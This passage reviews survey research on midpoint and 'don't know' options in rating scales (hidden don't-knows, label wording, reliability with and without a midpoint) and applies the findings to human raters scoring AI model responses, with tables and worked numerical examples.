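In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) asked survey respondents what they meant by choosing the middle option. Their data come from face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people in Britain in spring 2008. Each person was randomly assigned one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, or whether they agreed that the advantages of genetically modified (GM) food outweigh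 any dangers. A printed card showed five options with a "neither/nor" in the middle. "Don't know" wasn't on the card, but interviewers accepted it if people said it.

Depending on the question, between 12% and 30% chose the middle, and another 18% to 30% said they didn't know. The interviewer then asked everyone who had chosen the middle whether they didn't really have an opinion, had an opinion "right in the middle", or neither. People who said neither explained their choice in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

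| Of those who chose the middle | European Commission | Nanotechnology | GM food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said their opinion was in the middle | 16% | 13% | 25% |
| Said they had no opinion | 65% | 66% | 53% |
| Said neither description fitted | 18% | 22% | 21% |
| Neutral, after coding | 18% | 13% | 26% |
| Hidden don't know, after coding | 79% | 84% | 69% |
| Unclear, after coding | 3% | 3% | 5% |

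The coding was a bit rough. On the question about the Commission, 57 people explained their choice, and coders counted 42 of them as don't knows, mostly because they said they didn't know or didn't have enough information. The coders counted six as neutral, but three had said that the Commission doesn't have Britain's interests at heart, which sounds like a complaint. This hardly affects the result, because more than half of the midpoint choosers on every question had already said that they had no opinion.

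The wording of the middle option probably contributed. Someone with no view of the European Commission is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with it, so they can choose the middle without saying anything false. An option such as "keep spending the same" differs because it names a policy.

Hidden don't knows can also change researchers' conclusions about which groups hold which opinions. Sturgis and colleagues used people's age, sex, education and other characteristics to predict their satisfaction with the Commission. Men were significantly more satisfied than women when the hidden don't knows were counted as neutral, but when they were excluded, the coefficient fell from 0.30 to 0.18 and was no longer significant.

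This is weaker evidence than the table. The second analysis had 479 people, against 735 in the first, so its estimates were less precise, and a fall of 0.12 is smaller than the standard error of the original estimate (0.14). Sturgis and colleagues also say that the effect of political interest disappeared, but its coefficient fell only from 0.12 to 0.11. They had no outside measure of people's attitudes, so they had to assume that removing the hidden don't knows made the data more accurate.

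Suppose ten raters score the long answer about the database. Four of them understand the code and give it 1, 1, 2 and 2, an average of 1.5. The other six don't understand it and give it a 3, which raises the overall average to 2.4.

### Embarrassment or saved effort?

Sturgis and colleagues think embarrassment is a better explanation than saving effort for why people say "neither" instead of "don't know". People who call themselves interested in politics may feel they ought to have a view on the European Commission, and the middle option lets them avoid admitting they don't.

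To test this, they compared people who had openly said "don't know" with people whose midpoint answers turned out to be hidden don't knows. On the Commission, 46% of those who hid their don't know were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who admitted it. On GM food, 36% of those who hid it were fairly or very interested in science, compared with 24% of those who admitted it. The nanotechnology gap was in the same direction (38% against 32%) but wasn't quite statistically significant.

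This counts against satisficing because, in Krosnick's theory, people who care about a topic are more motivated to answer carefully. If the midpoint were mainly a way to save effort, it should have attracted the people who didn't care.

But the comparison only includes people with no opinion, and Krosnick counts "don't know" as a shortcut too. Choosing the midpoint and choosing "don't know" each take about a second, and it isn't obvious which a lazy person would prefer. So the result is good evidence that something besides effort affects the choice between them. It is much weaker evidence about people who do have an opinion and pick the middle to avoid working it out.

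Another explanation was that "don't know" wasn't on the card, and interested people may have been better at following instructions and choosing something that was. In October 2008, Sturgis and colleagues put the Commission and GM questions to 2,084 new people and showed a random half of them a card that included "don't know". This made almost no difference to how many chose the middle. On the Commission, 23.9% chose it with "don't know" on the card and 24.7% without. On GM food, the figures were 25.0% and 27.6%. After the follow-up question, only 5% to 8% of people in any group counted as neutral.

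More people said "don't know" about the Commission when the option was on the card (31% against 24%), but fewer gave satisfied or dissatisfied answers. Some of the extra people who said "don't know" may have had a real opinion and chosen the easier answer, and others might otherwise have made an opinion up. Whether to offer the option depends on more than its effect on midpoints, but it clearly didn't get people who were using the midpoint to mean "don't know" to say so.

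A rater working alone may still have a reputation to protect, even with no interviewer to feel embarrassed in front of. Someone hired for their knowledge of databases, for example, might not want a record of choosing "cannot judge" on database questions.

The rates in the table shouldn't be applied to other scales. Sturgis and colleagues chose topics that few people think about, so that enough people would have no opinion, and they expect fewer hidden don't knows on familiar issues. The follow-up also listed "I don't really have an opinion" first, and people in a hurry tend to take the first acceptable option. For most raters, the stain advice is probably closer to a familiar issue than the database answer, which is more like nanotechnology.

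### Do people in the middle belong there?

Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They looked for people with mild views who choose the middle despite leaning one way. In two American surveys from 2006, people first said whether they approved, disapproved, or neither approved nor disapproved of President Bush's performance. Those who chose the middle then said whether they leaned towards approving, towards disapproving, or neither way.

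If many of them were really mild supporters or critics, moving them off the midpoint should make the scale more accurate. Malhotra and colleagues measured accuracy by checking how well people's ratings predicted related opinions, such as how many billions of dollars the government should spend on the military. They put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted

C = α + bI + ε,

where I is the rating, C is the related opinion, α is a constant, ε is random error and b is the slope. Random error in the ratings flattens the slope, so they treated a steeper slope as a sign of a more valid scale.

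Asking people who approved or disapproved how strongly they felt made the slope steeper, but moving the leaners off the midpoint reduced it by 0.008 in the online survey (881 people, not significant) and by 0.024 in the telephone survey (675 people, significant). Grouping the leaners with people who approved or disapproved only slightly didn't make the slope steeper either.

Malhotra and colleagues got much the same result from surveys in 1989 and 1990, which had vaguer middle options such as spending "about" the same. Moving the leaners off the midpoint still brought no gain, even though a vague label might have drawn in more people with mild views. They concluded that people who had placed themselves at the midpoint generally belonged there.

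Both conclusions can be right, because the two teams asked different follow-up questions. Malhotra and colleagues asked which way people leaned, but not whether they had an opinion. Someone with no opinion doesn't lean either way, so they would stay in the middle and look correctly placed. For example, a rater who can't read the database code would truthfully say that they don't lean towards "helpful" or "unhelpful", and would say that they can't judge only if the form asked.

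The topics also differed. Most Americans presumably had a view of President Bush by 2006, so there would be few hidden don't knows to find. A slope may also not be very sensitive to them. If people with no opinion of the president want roughly average military spending, leaving them at the midpoint hardly changes b.

So the American surveys are decent evidence against the idea that many people who choose the middle are hiding a mild preference, but they don't show that everyone who chooses it is neutral. *I have to pick a percentage now* draws on 20 in-depth interviews conducted for the same 2006 telephone survey, and distinguishes what people want to communicate from how they reason their way to a middle option. Interviewees meant different things by "neither" and used various strategies to fit their views to it.

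### What people say when they can explain freely

A follow-up question with fixed answers may suggest reasons that people wouldn't have given themselves. Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson (2019), in *Reasons for Choosing the Midpoint in Response Scales*, avoided this by using an empty text box. They asked 9,056 members of a Swedish online panel about proposals to increase the number of wolves in Sweden and to raise unemployment benefits. Anyone who chose the middle then explained why in the box.

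Being torn and wanting to keep things as they are counted as reasons that fit a middle position. On wolves, 27% of people who chose the midpoint gave only these reasons, while 61% gave only reasons that didn't fit, such as knowing too little, having no opinion or finding the issue unimportant. People had clearer views on unemployment benefits, where 35% of those who chose the midpoint gave only fitting reasons. These figures are for people who had no "don't know" option.

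In a smaller follow-up in 2019, Lindgren and colleagues also asked people at the other points of the scale to explain their answers, because anyone asked to justify an opinion on wolves might say they don't know enough. In their preliminary coding, 48% of midpoint choosers mentioned a lack of knowledge, compared with no more than 4% of people at any other point. Only 5% of midpoint choosers mentioned being torn.

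Adding a "don't know" option helped somewhat in Sweden. On wolves, the share of ratings at the midpoint fell from 41% to 33%, and the share of midpoint choosers who gave only fitting reasons rose from 27% to 35%. On unemployment benefits, the share giving only fitting reasons rose from 35% to 46%. Many people still chose the midpoint when they meant "don't know", but the option helped more than it did in Britain, possibly because the Swedes answered online, where admitting ignorance is less embarrassing. If so, raters working at a screen may behave more like the Swedes.

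Offering a "don't know" option had an even larger effect in an online survey of 1,282 students at an Austrian university about student participation. Students without the option chose the middle for about seven out of twenty items, compared with about four for those who had it. The drop was larger among students who hadn't voted in student elections and so probably knew less about the subject. Adding a middle option barely reduced the number of "don't know" answers. We'd expect this pattern if people who know too little choose the middle when they can't answer "don't know", but neutral people don't answer "don't know" when there is no middle option.

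All of these comparisons are between different groups of people, and giving the same people both versions of a form is a more direct test. In one study, 118 American students completed a 100-item personality questionnaire twice, a week apart, once with an option for "not sure" or "not applicable" and once without it. For items where students used that option, they chose the middle 108 times on the other version and left the item blank only 8 times. Researchers call this using the middle as a "dumping ground". The researchers had replaced common words with rare ones in 19 of the 25 items that prompted it.

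Using the midpoint this way did little harm, however. Students chose the extra option for only about 1% of their answers, and their scores were about as reliable without it. Midpoint ratings that really mean "don't know" matter most when many raters don't know enough to judge the same response.

Unclear questions also push people to the middle. *Middle category endorsement in odd-numbered Likert response scales*, Kulas and Stachowski's study of personality questionnaires, found that middle answers were relatively slow, tended to mean "it depends", and were much more common when the item was unclear. The slowness doesn't fit well with the idea that people choose the middle to save effort, although a slow answer isn't always a careful one.

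Many 3s may therefore be a sign of a badly defined criterion. If the guidelines leave "helpful" vague, careful raters may think hard about the stain advice and still choose 3, and replacing them with more diligent raters wouldn't fix the problem.

### What the label invites

The label on the middle button affects which of these meanings a rater can honestly express. *Mismatching middle options* (Höhne and Krebs, 2020) distinguishes "neither/nor", which suggests a neutral position or none at all, from "partly/partly", which suggests positive and negative feelings at once. The stain advice clearly fits "partly/partly". Calling it "neither helpful nor unhelpful" would be odd, since it is both helpful and unhelpful.

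Here is how some common labels would work for that response:

| Label on the 3 | What a 3 would mean | Who else might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither helpful nor unhelpful | Reading it makes no difference to the user | A rater who can't judge it |
| Partly helpful, partly unhelpful | Good vinegar tip, bad washing advice | A rater who found one small flaw in a good answer |
| It depends | Fine for some jumpers, ruinous for others | Almost anyone, since most advice depends on something |
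| Moderately helpful | Some help, but well short of the best | A rater averaging a very good part and a very bad one |
| Fair | Passable | A rater who thinks "fair" is a polite word for poor |
| Average | About as good as other answers the rater has seen | A rater who has seen mostly bad answers |

The meaning of "fair" depends on the other labels on the scale. On a scale of "very good, good, fair, poor, very poor", it is the midpoint. On a health scale of "excellent, very good, good, fair, bad", the midpoint is "good" and "fair" is the second-worst answer. If a team used the health labels to rate model responses, a 3 would mean that the rater thought the response was good.

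If the midpoint is labeled "average", raters have to compare the response with others, although they are supposed to score it on its own. If a model's answers all improve by the same amount, the typical answer is still average, and a rater who takes the label literally will keep giving it a 3.

No label can show both how good the vinegar tip was and how bad the washing advice was. Asking about the good and the bad separately could show both, but it doesn't seem to work well. *Satisfied With Your Satisfaction Scale* (Sedley, 2022) describes a Google experiment on satisfaction surveys inside products. Some users rated their satisfaction and dissatisfaction on separate scales, while others used an ordinary five-point bipolar scale. Sedley checked the answers against what users did, and the separate scales performed poorly. A two-step version, which asked first for direction and then for strength,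 did no better than the ordinary scale.

The label on the middle option can greatly change how many people choose it. Stefkovics and Höhne (2024), in *Examining the Link between the ‘Middle Means Typical’ Heuristic and Answer Behavior*, asked 4,679 members of a German online panel how well four statements described them. When the middle option was "it depends", 30% to 33% chose it for the statement about trusting others easily. When it was "neither/nor", 16% did, and many more people said that the statement was somewhat true of them. "It depends" also drew more middle answers on the other three statements. The "it depends" scale was unipolar and the "neither/nor" scale was bipolar, so the middle label may not explain the whole difference. Still, "it depends" is an easy answer to give about one's own character, and would be just as easy to give about a model's advice.

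Smaller changes in wording have had smaller effects, at least in German surveys. Höhne and Krebs gave 1,641 smartphone users a unipolar agreement scale with either "agree moderately" or "partly/partly" in the middle. "Partly/partly" belongs on a bipolar scale, so it didn't match the other options. Using it made answers slightly more positive overall, but the share of middle answers differed significantly on only one of five questions, and reliability was nearly identical (0.80 and 0.81).

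Schick, Behr and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a Single Best Way how to Word a Typical English*, compared four agree–disagree scales that German surveys already use, with 1,010 people and 15 statements. They found no systematic differences between the scales. The few significant differences mostly involved the only scale with "partly/partly" in the middle, and came mainly from less educated people. That scale also differed from the others in other respects, so its midpoint may not have caused them.

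Menold (2023), in *Verbalization of Rating Scales Taking Account of Their Polarity*, did find that a middle label that didn't match the scale's polarity tended to reduce reliability and validity and make the gaps between points uneven in experiments with seven-point scales. The evidence is mixed, but a matching label has no downside. The cover-letter scale that starts at "Not likely at all" and puts "Neutral" in the middle could use "moderately likely" instead.

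Sturgis and colleagues would keep a midpoint, since some people really are neutral, but they doubt that "neither/nor" is the right label. Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024), in *Neither agree nor disagree*, likewise allow that a midpoint might improve a scale if people use it as intended. For rating a single response, a unipolar scale with "moderately helpful" as its midpoint avoids the worst of the ambiguity. A rater who can't read the code in a response has no grounds for calling it moderately helpful, but might still choose that option.

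### Reading the middle as typical

People may also assume from its position that the middle option is the most typical answer, and place themselves relative to it, a heuristic called "middle means typical". A rater who did this would give a 3 to an ordinary answer from an excellent model, even if the scale defines 3 as "moderately helpful".

The evidence for this comes mostly from studies of page layout. In a 2004 experiment that Stefkovics and Höhne describe, people chose from five options between "far too much" and "far too little", with "about the right amount" in the middle. When "don't know" and "no opinion" were added to the end of the same list, "too little" became the fourth of seven entries, and answers shifted towards it. Separating the two extra options with a space or a line put the real midpoint back in the visual middle.

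Later tests have given the heuristic less support. A German replication with eye-tracking had mixed results, and its researchers concluded that few people, if any, use it. Stefkovics and Höhne found that setting "don't know" apart made no difference to people's answers. But theirs was a weak test, because they had only one extra option, which made six entries and left no single option in the visual middle.

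The jumper form should be safe either way, because its one "cannot judge" button is off to the side. A form that listed the scores 1 to 5 in a column, with "cannot judge" and "not applicable" directly underneath, would repeat the 2004 layout and put the 4 in the visual middle. A gap above the two extra buttons would be an easy precaution.

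## Do ratings get better or worse when the midpoint is removed?

A developer who can't tell why raters chose 3 might remove the 3, so that raters have to give the stain advice a 1, 2, 4 or 5. This should improve the ratings if most of the 3s came from raters who leaned one way but were saving effort, and make them worse if most came from raters who found the answer middling. Raters who used the 3 to mean "don't know" would have to guess.

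### What happens to the answers

Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980), in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*, ran six split-ballot tests that offered a middle option to only a random half of the sample. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that offering the option raised the share of neutral answers by 15 to 49 percentage points in these tests, and by 10 to 20 points in a similar series by Presser and Schuman.

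In Presser and Schuman's experiments, the middle option drew people from both sides in proportion, so the balance between those for and against stayed the same. When this happens, researchers can drop the neutral answers and get the same balance from either version of the question. But the balance changed in two of the three experiments that Kalton and colleagues ran with three-point scales.

Survey analysts often distrust such percentages and compare groups instead, assuming that any effect of the question's form cancels out. A developer makes the same assumption when comparing two models' average scores from the same form. The early experiments gave this assumption some support. Kalton and colleagues found few significant differences between social groups in how strongly the middle option affected them, and Kalton and Schuman found little evidence that it changed how opinions related to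 other variables. But they thought it dangerous to rely on the assumption uncritically, because the percentages had moved so much.

Comparing scores from different forms is much riskier. For *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles* (2010), Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert randomly gave 1,207 Belgian men one of eight agree–disagree scales, which had four to seven points and labels on every point or only on the ends. Two questions asked whether the men would like to try a product and would consider buying it. Between 22.6% and 60.6% agreed, depending on the scale. Both the labels and the presence of a midpoint made a significant difference. A team that reports the share of responses scored 4 or 5 could therefore see that share jump after removing the midpoint, even if its model hadn't changed.

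As in the German survey about success in life, a difference between versions of a question doesn't show which is more accurate. Researchers can check whether the answers relate to other answers as theory predicts, but Kalton and Schuman point out that a poor fit may mean the theory is wrong, and a good fit may arise because the questions share a format. Most research on midpoints has nevertheless relied on split-ballot designs, which compare such versions, according to *Middle alternatives revisited*.

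### Are answers more consistent with a midpoint?

Kankaraš and Capecchi compared the quality of answers given with and without a midpoint, using an online pilot study for the OECD with 108 personality items. One version had five options, with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle, and the other left that option out. In the first phase, 2,970 people in the United States and Britain each got one version at random. In the second, 1,606 Americans answered some of the items in both versions, in random order.

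The items formed twelve scales, such as extraversion and self-efficacy. To measure each scale's reliability, Kankaraš and Capecchi used Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score),

where k is the number of items. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies far more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1. They also calculated how much of the variation in the answers a single underlying factor could explain.

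| Average over twelve scales | With midpoint | Without midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, separate groups | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Alpha, same people | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Variance explained by first factor, separate groups | 39.3% | 36.4% |
| Variance explained by first factor, same people | 40.9% | 38.0% |

The midpoint version did slightly better on every average. Part of its advantage in explained variance comes from one scale, persistence. In the separate groups, the first factor explained 27.7% of that scale's variance with a midpoint and 18.3% without. Leaving the scale out reduces the average advantage from 2.9 to 2.3 percentage points.

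The gain may also have little to do with the midpoint. The version with a midpoint had five options and the version without one had four, and reliability often rises with the number of options. A six-option version without a midpoint would have helped to separate the two explanations.

As a rough test of validity, Kankaraš and Capecchi checked how the scales correlated with other things people reported about their lives. The correlations were mostly similar in the two versions, though those with job and life satisfaction were slightly stronger when there was a midpoint. For example, the correlation between extraversion and life satisfaction was 0.43 with a midpoint and 0.36 without one. But people reported their satisfaction in the same questionnaire, so their habits in using scales could have affected both measures.

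In the second phase, when the midpoint was no longer available, more than 90% of those who had chosen it moved to plain "agree" or "disagree" rather than to a "strongly" option. Kankaraš and Capecchi take this as a sign that most had used the midpoint properly. The result does suggest that few answers were erratic, but someone with a mild leaning would also choose "agree" over "strongly agree", and someone saving effort might too.

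These people didn't split evenly, either. On scales where most people agreed, those who had chosen the midpoint mostly agreed too. The first phase also suggests an uneven split. Its four options were coded 1, 2, 4 and 5, so an even split would have left the averages unchanged, but most items shifted slightly towards the more flattering answer when there was no midpoint. The average for "Is curious about many different things" was 0.17 points higher, one of the largest shifts. Some people may have had mild leanings that the midpoint concealed, while others may have resolved their doubts in their own favour.

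People seemed to use the midpoint evasively on the two most sensitive scales, integrity and agreeableness, which cover behavior such as cheating and starting arguments. Neutral answers were less informative about people's traits on these scales than on most others. Among people who answered both versions, including a midpoint also improved explained variance least on these two scales (a loss of 0.1 points on integrity and a gain of 0.5 on agreeableness).

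Kankaraš and Capecchi found no sign that people used the midpoint to save effort or hide a "don't know". However, they had excluded anyone who finished the roughly 20-minute questionnaire in under six minutes, as well as people who did badly on several quality checks, such as a question about whether they had flown to the International Space Station. The questionnaire also asked about traits like talkativeness, which people usually know about themselves, so few would have had a "don't know" to hide. Raters judging an answer about an unfamiliar database at the end of a shift may have more reason to use the midpoint in both ways.

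### Why consistency can mislead

A higher alpha with a midpoint doesn't prove that the midpoint answers are honest. Suppose someone clicks the middle for every item on a scale where the average is near the middle. Their answers add almost nothing to the variance of the items or the total, so alpha barely changes. If the midpoint is removed and this person guesses instead, the guesses add variance to each item without making the items agree, and alpha falls. The version with the midpoint then has the higher alpha, although it has measured nothing about this person.

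In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick (1991) expected scales with a midpoint to be more reliable than scales without one. One of their reasons was that people without an opinion might choose the midpoint as a safe answer, and do so quite reliably.

They tested the idea on 96 attitude questions from American surveys that had interviewed the same people three times. Two interviews wouldn't have been enough, because an answer can change through random error or because the person has changed their mind. With three, and assuming that reliability stays constant, researchers can estimate it as

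reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃,

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second answers, and so on. For example, correlations of 0.5 between neighbouring interviews and 0.4 between the first and last give a reliability of 0.25 / 0.4, or about 0.63. The method treats the drop from 0.5 to 0.4 as real change.

Their prediction failed. Three-point scales were less reliable than two-point and four-point scales, and five-point agree–disagree scales were no more reliable than four-point rating scales. Alwin and Krosnick concluded that a midpoint may lower reliability on short scales. On a three-point scale, someone mildly in favour has to choose between "neither" and the answer an enthusiast would give, and may choose differently next time.

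That problem is much smaller on a five-point scale, where a mild leaning has its own option. The comparison also wasn't an experiment. Questions on different topics used different scales, and average reliability varied by topic, from 0.48 for people's political influence to 0.72 for ratings of candidates. The researchers adjusted for topic where they could, but the result is still weak evidence against a midpoint on a five-point form.

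In *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic (2000) analyzed an experiment from a 1992 European survey about science and technology. Offering a midpoint reduced random error, and so raised reliability, without affecting validity. They recommended including one. The result is consistent with people choosing the midpoint to express a neutral view, but random error could also fall if people consistently chose it as a safe answer.

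Other comparisons have found no difference in reliability or validity. Kankaraš and Capecchi mention one in which a midpoint seemed to make individual items less stable but made a set of items more coherent. Model ratings often measure helpfulness with a single question, so the stability of individual items matters more, and a gain in coherence (alpha) across eight or twelve items might not carry over.

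### When the middle is a real position

Whether removing the midpoint does harm seems to depend on what the midpoint means. *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (2020) compared several kinds of question across six American telephone surveys. Omitting the middle option reduced data quality when that option was "about equally" or "fair". On unipolar questions, omitting it never improved quality. The unipolar result is probably the most relevant to the jumper form, which uses a unipolar scale.

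On bipolar questions with "neither good nor bad" in the middle, asking people who chose it whether they leaned one way produced a marginally significant gain. Malhotra and colleagues had found no gain from moving such leaners off the midpoint, and a small loss in one survey. A follow-up question may be worth testing, but there is little evidence for it.

Researchers can also check whether a neutral answer occupies its own place on the scale. Item response theory uses all of a person's answers to estimate where they stand on an underlying trait, then models how likely each answer is at each level of that trait. In the version that Kankaraš and Capecchi used, called the partial credit model, the choice between two neighbouring options follows

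ln(P(neutral) / P(disagree)) = θ − δ₁ and ln(P(agree) / P(neutral)) = θ − δ₂,

where θ is the person's level of the trait and δ₁ and δ₂ are thresholds that the model estimates from the data. If δ₁ is −0.4 and δ₂ is 0.6, people between those levels are more likely to answer "neutral" than either "agree" or "disagree". If the thresholds are the other way round, "neutral" isn't the most likely answer at any level. In Kankaraš and Capecchi's data, the curve for the neutral answer lay between those for "agree" and "disagree" on all twelve scales.

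Mariano, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Inclusion of Neutral Response Categories Using an Item Response Theory Approach*, applied item response theory to a randomized survey of teachers about school climate. According to *Should Survey Likert Scales Include Neutral Response Categories?* (2024), the US Department of Justice's summary of the study, a well-defined segment of teachers preferred the neutral answer on nearly two-thirds of the items. This segment varied from item to item, even within a scale. Removing the neutral option could therefore distort conclusions about single items more than those about whole scales.

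Mariano and colleagues recommend including a neutral option in new scales and reconsidering it if a large enough sample shows that people aren't using it. They also want every report to state whether the scale had a neutral option. This would be just as useful in reports of model ratings.

This method can miss low-effort answering, though. If someone answers "neutral" to everything to avoid thinking, the model will usually place them near the middle of the trait, where neutral answers are supposed to come from. The curve can therefore look right even when some respondents never considered the questions.

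### Forcing a choice on mixed feelings

A rater who finds the stain advice bland and one who finds it half excellent and half terrible may both click 3, but they are likely to react differently if that option is removed. *Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies of how consumers' judgments change without a neutral option. Removing it affected judgments of products with both very good and very bad features more than judgments of products that were average in every respect. It also led people to favour whichever product was better on the more important feature, and made them more averse to risk.

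Suppose the stain advice and a bland answer about cold water both average 3 on the five-button form. If the 3 is removed, raters of the bland answer might split evenly between 2 and 4, and its average would stay at 3. Raters of the stain advice might all decide by what they care about most. If that is the jumper, the advice would get mostly 2s, and its average would fall below the bland answer's.

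This gap might be useful to a developer who wants to catch harmful advice, but the scores now depend more on which feature the raters consider most important, and they don't show that the raters also liked the vinegar tip. The scores may also depend on personality, since *Coping with Ambivalence* found that the effects of removing the midpoint varied with how much people enjoy thinking and how well they tolerate ambiguity. Asking raters separately about possible harm would be a more direct way to find the bad wash.

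Weijters and colleagues expected people with mixed feelings to answer more negatively when forced to choose, because resolving a conflict is unpleasant. Their results fit this, since adding a midpoint took more answers from the "disagree" side than from the "agree" side. The midpoint also reduced contradictory answers to pairs of opposed statements, such as "I love this brand" and "I find this a very bad brand". More people rejected both statements (39%) than accepted both (2%).

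The drop in contradictions is weaker evidence of better answers than it seems. Weijters and colleagues counted a pair of answers as contradictory only if both fell on the same side of the scale, so a pair with a midpoint answer could never count. Even a counted pair may not be a real contradiction, because someone who thinks a brand is all right can honestly reject both statements.

Of these studies, *Does Removing the Neutral Response Option Affect Rating Behavior?*, a small one by the consultants Lewis and Sauro, comes closest to rating a finished piece of work. They asked 200 Americans to rate their past experiences of buying something on Amazon and working out the total cost of a mobile phone plan. Each person rated one experience on scales with a midpoint and the other on scales without one. Only 2 of 32 comparisons between the formats were significant, about as many as would be expected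 by chance. Including data from an earlier study, their best estimate was that removing the midpoint raised average scores by 1.5% of the scale's range.

Over 90% of participants noticed no difference between the scales. But even the phone plan got ratings in the upper part of the scale, so few people may have wanted the midpoint. The study suggests that removing the midpoint does little when most ratings are good, but it doesn't show what happens with mediocre work.

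### Noise against saved effort

A worked example shows why the quality of the responses matters. Suppose a response is exactly neutral. Each rater's impression of it is off by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 scale points. On the five-button form, raters click 3 if their impression is between −0.5 and 0.5, which is within one standard deviation of the truth. About 68% of them do so, and about 16% each click 2 and 4. (Fewer than 1 in 300 would go as far as 1 or 5, so the example ignores them.) The variance of the ratings is

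0.16 × (2 − 3)² + 0.68 × (3 − 3)² + 0.16 × (4 − 3)² = 0.32.

Without the 3, every rater whose impression is slightly negative clicks 2 and every rater whose impression is slightly positive clicks 4. The ratings split evenly, and their variance is

0.5 × (2 − 3)² + 0.5 × (4 − 3)² = 1.

Both forms give the right average with enough raters, but the four-button form needs about three times as many to reach the same precision. With five raters, its average would typically be off by about 0.45 points, compared with 0.25 on the five-button form.

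Part of this difference comes from still scoring the middle two buttons as 2 and 4. If the developer spaced the four scores evenly from 1 to 5, those buttons would count as 2.33 and 3.67, and the variance would be 0.44. The disadvantage disappears for clearly good responses. If a response is a full point above neutral and raters click 5 for impressions more than 1.5 points above neutral, the variance is about 0.32 with a midpoint and 0.24 without, because the "4" category is wider without a midpoint and more of the varying impressions get the same score.

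Now suppose that a fifth of the raters click 3 on the five-button form without judging the response. If the response is neutral, 3 happens to be the right score, so the variance falls from 0.32 to 0.25 and the chance that two random raters give the same score rises from 52% to 59%. A developer who checked only agreement would think the ratings had improved.

Raters who choose the midpoint to save effort distort the averages of responses that don't deserve a 3. Suppose they make up 20% of raters. If careful raters give a poor response an average of 2, its overall average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. A good response that deserves a 4 gets 3.8. The gap between the two shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, and hiring more raters won't restore it if the same share choose the midpoint.

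Whether removing the 3 restores it depends on what the effort-savers do next. For simplicity, the figures below assume that careful raters still average 2 and 4:

| What the effort-savers do without a 3 | Average for the poor response | Average for the good response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the response carefully | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Choose 2 or 4 at random | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Always choose 4 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

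Removing the midpoint improves ratings only if the raters who would have chosen it judge each response carefully instead. If they guess, the gap between the ratings of good and poor responses stays as small as before, and the ratings become noisier. If they always choose 4, poor responses are rated even higher than they were with a midpoint.

Removing the midpoint doesn't make raters more able or more motivated, and it may make the task harder, so there is little reason to expect them to judge more carefully. None of the studies above shows that people who had been saving effort start thinking about their answers when the midpoint is removed.

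A project could test this on its own raters by mixing in some responses with deliberate faults and randomly assigning each rater to a scale with or without a midpoint. If the average ratings of sound and faulty responses are no further apart without the midpoint, removing it has probably just turned some of the 3s into guesses.

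## Should raters be allowed to say "don't know"?

A rater who can't read the code in the database answer has to guess at a score unless the form has a don't-know option, an answer outside the scale that lets the rater decline to rate. The "cannot judge" button on the jumper form is one example. Whether such an option improves the data depends on who chooses it. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether people who answer "don't know" mostly have no opinion, or have one but don't want to work it out.

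### Two accounts of the same button

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many survey answers aren't opinions at all. His data came from Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had flipped coins. People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been better predictors.

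Converse's explanation was that the public contains two groups, one with firm opinions that never change and one with no opinion that answers at random. He tested this on a question about whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must belong to the random group, so their second and third answers should be unrelated. The people who didn't switch would include some with firm opinions and some who happened to guess the same way twice, and Converse calculated that their answers should correlate at 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 for those who switched and 0.49 for those who didn't. He estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion on this question. Researchers now call the other people's answers non-attitudes.

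The two-group model fitted the other questions less well. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply based on the same interviews, rejected the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because people's answers can vary somewhat even when their attitudes are real. Converse had considered a similar objection for the question about private business and thought it absurd, because it would require everyone without a firm opinion to be in perfectly balanced conflict.

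If Converse was right about even some people, a don't-know option should remove noise by giving them something true to say. Satisficing theory predicts that the option will also attract people who do have an opinion, or could form one, and would rather not make the effort. Both accounts predict that more people will say "don't know" when they can, so researchers need other evidence to decide between them:

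| | If people would otherwise invent an answer | If people would otherwise work out an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the option | People who know least about the topic | People who are tired, unmotivated or less able |
| Quality of the remaining answers | Better than without the option | No better than without the option |
| What the same people say when they don't have the option | Something close to random | A real opinion |

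### Nine experiments

In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) tested these predictions with nine experiments in three household surveys. They concluded that offering a "no opinion" option may not improve the data and may lose some meaningful opinions. Many survey organisations now leave it out.

One of the surveys was an election panel, which interviewed the same people more than once. Offering a no-opinion option made the remaining answers no more consistent from one interview to the next. If people without opinions invent answers when they have no alternative, the group without the option should have contradicted itself more often.

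In another survey, people voted in an imaginary referendum on a plan to deal with oil spills, and the researchers varied how much the plan would cost their household. Voters who are paying attention should be less willing to support the plan as the price rises, while the price won't affect people who vote at random. Offering people the chance to abstain raised abstentions from 4.7% to 17.2%. If the extra abstainers would otherwise have voted at random, the remaining votes should have become more sensitive to price, but they didn't.

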